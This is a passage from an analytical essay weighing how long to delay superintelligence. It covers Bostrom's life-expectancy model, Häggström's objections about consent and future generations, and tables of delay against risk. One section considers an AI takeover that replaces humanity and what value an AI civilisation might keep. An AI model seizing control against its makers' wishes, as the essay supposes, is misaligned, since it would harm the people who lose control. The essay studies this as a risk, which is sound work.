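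The best delay can change considerably with the assumptions. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best delay is about nine years. Discounting later years of life by 3% a year raises this to about 15 years. If life after success is also twice as good, the best delay drops to about six years. If success adds only 20 years of life, with no discounting or improvement in quality, the best delay is about 30 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 11%. The case for hurrying therefore depends heavily on superintelligence defeating ageing soon after launch, and nobody can check in advance whether it would.

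Medical progress without superintelligence would also favour waiting. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait would then lead to no more deaths among them than a wait of about ten years would now. But old and sick people have less time to wait, and poor people have less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour a shorter delay.

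His most detailed models separate the years before anyone can build such a system from the period between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks and months after the system is built, when researchers can examine it and use it in their work, and then to slow down. A pause at that stage would reduce the risk more than an equally long pause today, and in many of his scenarios the best length is a few months or years. In some, it is worth speeding up development to reach that stage sooner. If developers can test the system, they should let the results determine when to launch, going ahead if it keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing, rather than set a date in advance.

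Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Giving later generations some weight

The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that this caveat isn't enough. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing which half of the analysis to publish first, since politicians and AI companies may act on it before Bostrom writes the other half. Häggström also objects that Bostrom mostly measures people's wellbeing rather than what they want. He suspects that most ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Finally, he criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

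Bostrom states in his subtitle that he restricts his analysis to one moral consideration, and it can be useful to work out what that consideration implies without treating it as the only one. But the comparison with surgery goes beyond that restriction. A patient normally agrees to an operation, and only the patient dies if it goes wrong. Launching superintelligence would risk the lives of people who never agreed to it and could prevent all later generations from being born.

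We can see how much this matters by adding F to Bostrom's model. The table shows the case of a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year. We assume that later people gain nothing from an earlier launch and lose F if the launch goes wrong.

| Value of later lives, F | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 years | 32% |
| 100 W | 10 years | 30% |
| 1,000 W | 20 years | 18% |
| 19,000 W | 101 years | 0.3% |

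Valuing the future at 100 W barely changes the case for delaying advanced AI, because people alive now already have up to 1,400 W at stake. Valuing it at 19,000 W favors a delay so long that nearly everyone alive today would die before the launch.

The 101-year wait is probably too long, because it assumes that safety work keeps reducing the risk at the same rate for a century and that nothing else could destroy humanity meanwhile. Suppose other causes carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, as in Stern's climate review, and a successful superintelligence would remove that risk. Someone with a very large F, who cares almost entirely about the distant future, should then launch once another year of waiting would add at least as much risk from other causes as it removed from AI. That happens after about 64 years, when the risk from AI has fallen to 1.9%.

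People who care mainly about themselves might still accept a longer delay. In the same case, the best launch date gives them a life expectancy of about 774 years. If they gave up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be 16% instead of 32%. The first few extra years of waiting reduce their life expectancy only slightly, because better odds for those who survive the wait nearly make up for the deaths during it.

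Another reply to Bostrom starts from his footnote saying that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. The model therefore treats a launch with a 32% chance of killing everyone as equally good as one that is certain to kill 32% of people, chosen at random, and give the rest long lives. Most people would find the second launch monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the first is worse, because it might prevent them from existing. So if the second is unacceptable, it is hard to see why the first should be acceptable.

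Two things may reasonably explain why the second launch seems so much worse than the first. Deliberately killing a third of humanity seems worse than taking a risk that might kill nobody, even when the expected number of deaths is the same. The second launch also divides people into winners and victims, while the first gives everyone the same fate, and some people think that kind of inequality is bad in itself. But neither explanation shows that the first launch is acceptable, and neither is a reason to ignore people who haven't been born yet.

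### If AI carried on without humanity

Some people accept that the distant future matters enormously but deny that an AI takeover would destroy it. The AI's civilisation might spread through the galaxy and create vast numbers of conscious minds. If those minds lived as well as humans would have, the total welfare of the future would be much the same. Human extinction would still be a disaster for the 8 billion people it killed, but the welfare of future generations would no longer be a reason to delay advanced AI.

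On this view, anyone who still wants to delay AI for the sake of the distant future probably cares about the human species rather than welfare. Every generation dies and leaves the world to people it will never meet, and few of us consider that a catastrophe. Replacement by AI would be another change of this kind, except that our successors wouldn't be our biological descendants. Because we know so little about what an AI civilisation would be like, we have no reason to assume it would be worth less than ours.

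The loss from a takeover would then be only the part of F that the AI's civilisation didn't replace. The table shows how this changes the delay example when F is 19,000 W and every extinction comes from an AI takeover.

| Value of the AI civilisation, compared with ours | Cut in risk needed to justify the delay |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0026 points |
| 50% | 0.0052 points |
| 90% | 0.026 points |
| 99% | 0.22 points |
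| 100% | 1.25 points |

If AI would preserve half the value of the future, the case for delay is almost as strong as before. Even if AI would preserve 90%, the cut in risk needed to justify delay is nearly fifty times smaller than when only people alive today count. So the argument against delay works only if AI would preserve nearly all the value of the future, or has a good chance of creating more than we would.

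Our ignorance about the value of an AI civilisation could provide that chance if it were equal in both directions. An AI civilisation that was as likely to be worth twice as much as ours as to be worth nothing would have the same expected value as ours. But our ignorance isn't equal, because we know that humans are conscious and that most of them care about their own welfare and their children's, while we don't know whether AI would be conscious. An AI that took over against our wishes would also have acquired goals that its makers didn't intend, and many possible goals have nothing to do with anyone's life going well. The parallel with ordinary generations is weak too, because children resemble their parents in consciousness and in most of what they care about.

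AI successors might still be valuable. Many people who study consciousness think it depends on how a mind processes information, not on what the mind is made of. If they are right, some AIs might well be conscious. Humans also have a poor record of caring for other minds, as their treatment of farmed animals shows.

However, if humanity survives, it can still create AI minds later, whereas human extinction would be hard to reverse. Suppose again that an AI civilisation is equally likely to be worth nothing or 2F. If humanity survives and learns which is true, it can build the AI civilisation if that is worth 2F and keep the human future, worth F, if not. Survival is then worth 1.5F on average, compared with F for a takeover, so someone with no preference for humans has a reason to delay. This assumes that people would learn the answer and act on it. They might instead refuse to create other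 minds, or create them and treat them badly.

Some people will still prefer a human future to an AI future with just as much welfare, because they think, like Frick, that humanity is valuable in itself.

### What the disagreements are about

Many of these disagreements are about F. Bostrom's calculations and Häggström's objections differ mainly over whether people who don't yet exist count, so the two could disagree even if they shared every forecast about AI. The debate about AI successors is also about F, or how much of it a takeover would destroy. The question of whether longer lives would mean a larger population is about F too, and the answer determines whether caring about the future makes Jones's planner more or less cautious. More safety research would settle none of these questions, although research into consciousness might help with the one about AI successors.

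Other disagreements are about Δ, how much a delay would reduce the risk. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail. Research might move to a less careful country or a secret military programme. Computers might keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance explosively once the pause ended. A false alarm might make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. A temporary ban might also become permanent, or the powers governments used to enforce it might lead to a dictatorship. These last two dangers would mainly make the future less valuable, so they could outweigh a real cut in the risk of extinction.

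Bostrom is least worried about a voluntary pause by the leading company that ends when a competitor catches up, because it needs no new authority and can't last long. But the leading companies are only months apart, so such a pause might be too short to help much. A government ban could last longer but would carry more of these dangers. An international ban might keep research from moving abroad, but it would need strict enforcement, and Bostrom thinks it would be the most likely to become permanent.

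A larger F makes it more important to estimate Δ accurately, but it has no bearing on whether Δ is positive. Suppose a pause has a 60% chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by one point. On average it cuts the risk by 0.2 points, which is worth about 38 W if F is 19,000 W. If the chances are reversed, the pause loses 38 W. People who care a lot about the distant future can be strongly for or against the same pause, depending on whether they expect it to hold.

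The first example's figure of 0.5 W for the loss from delay is far too low if Bostrom is right about ageing. If the risk stayed at 20%, people alive now would lose about 27 W from a year's delay. The delay would be worthwhile for them only if it cut the risk by nearly two percentage points. With an F of 19,000 W, a cut of 0.13 points would be enough, but that is still fifty times the cut needed in the original example. Someone who gives great weight to later generations therefore still needs to know how soon superintelligence would extend people's lives, and how much medicine could achieve without it.
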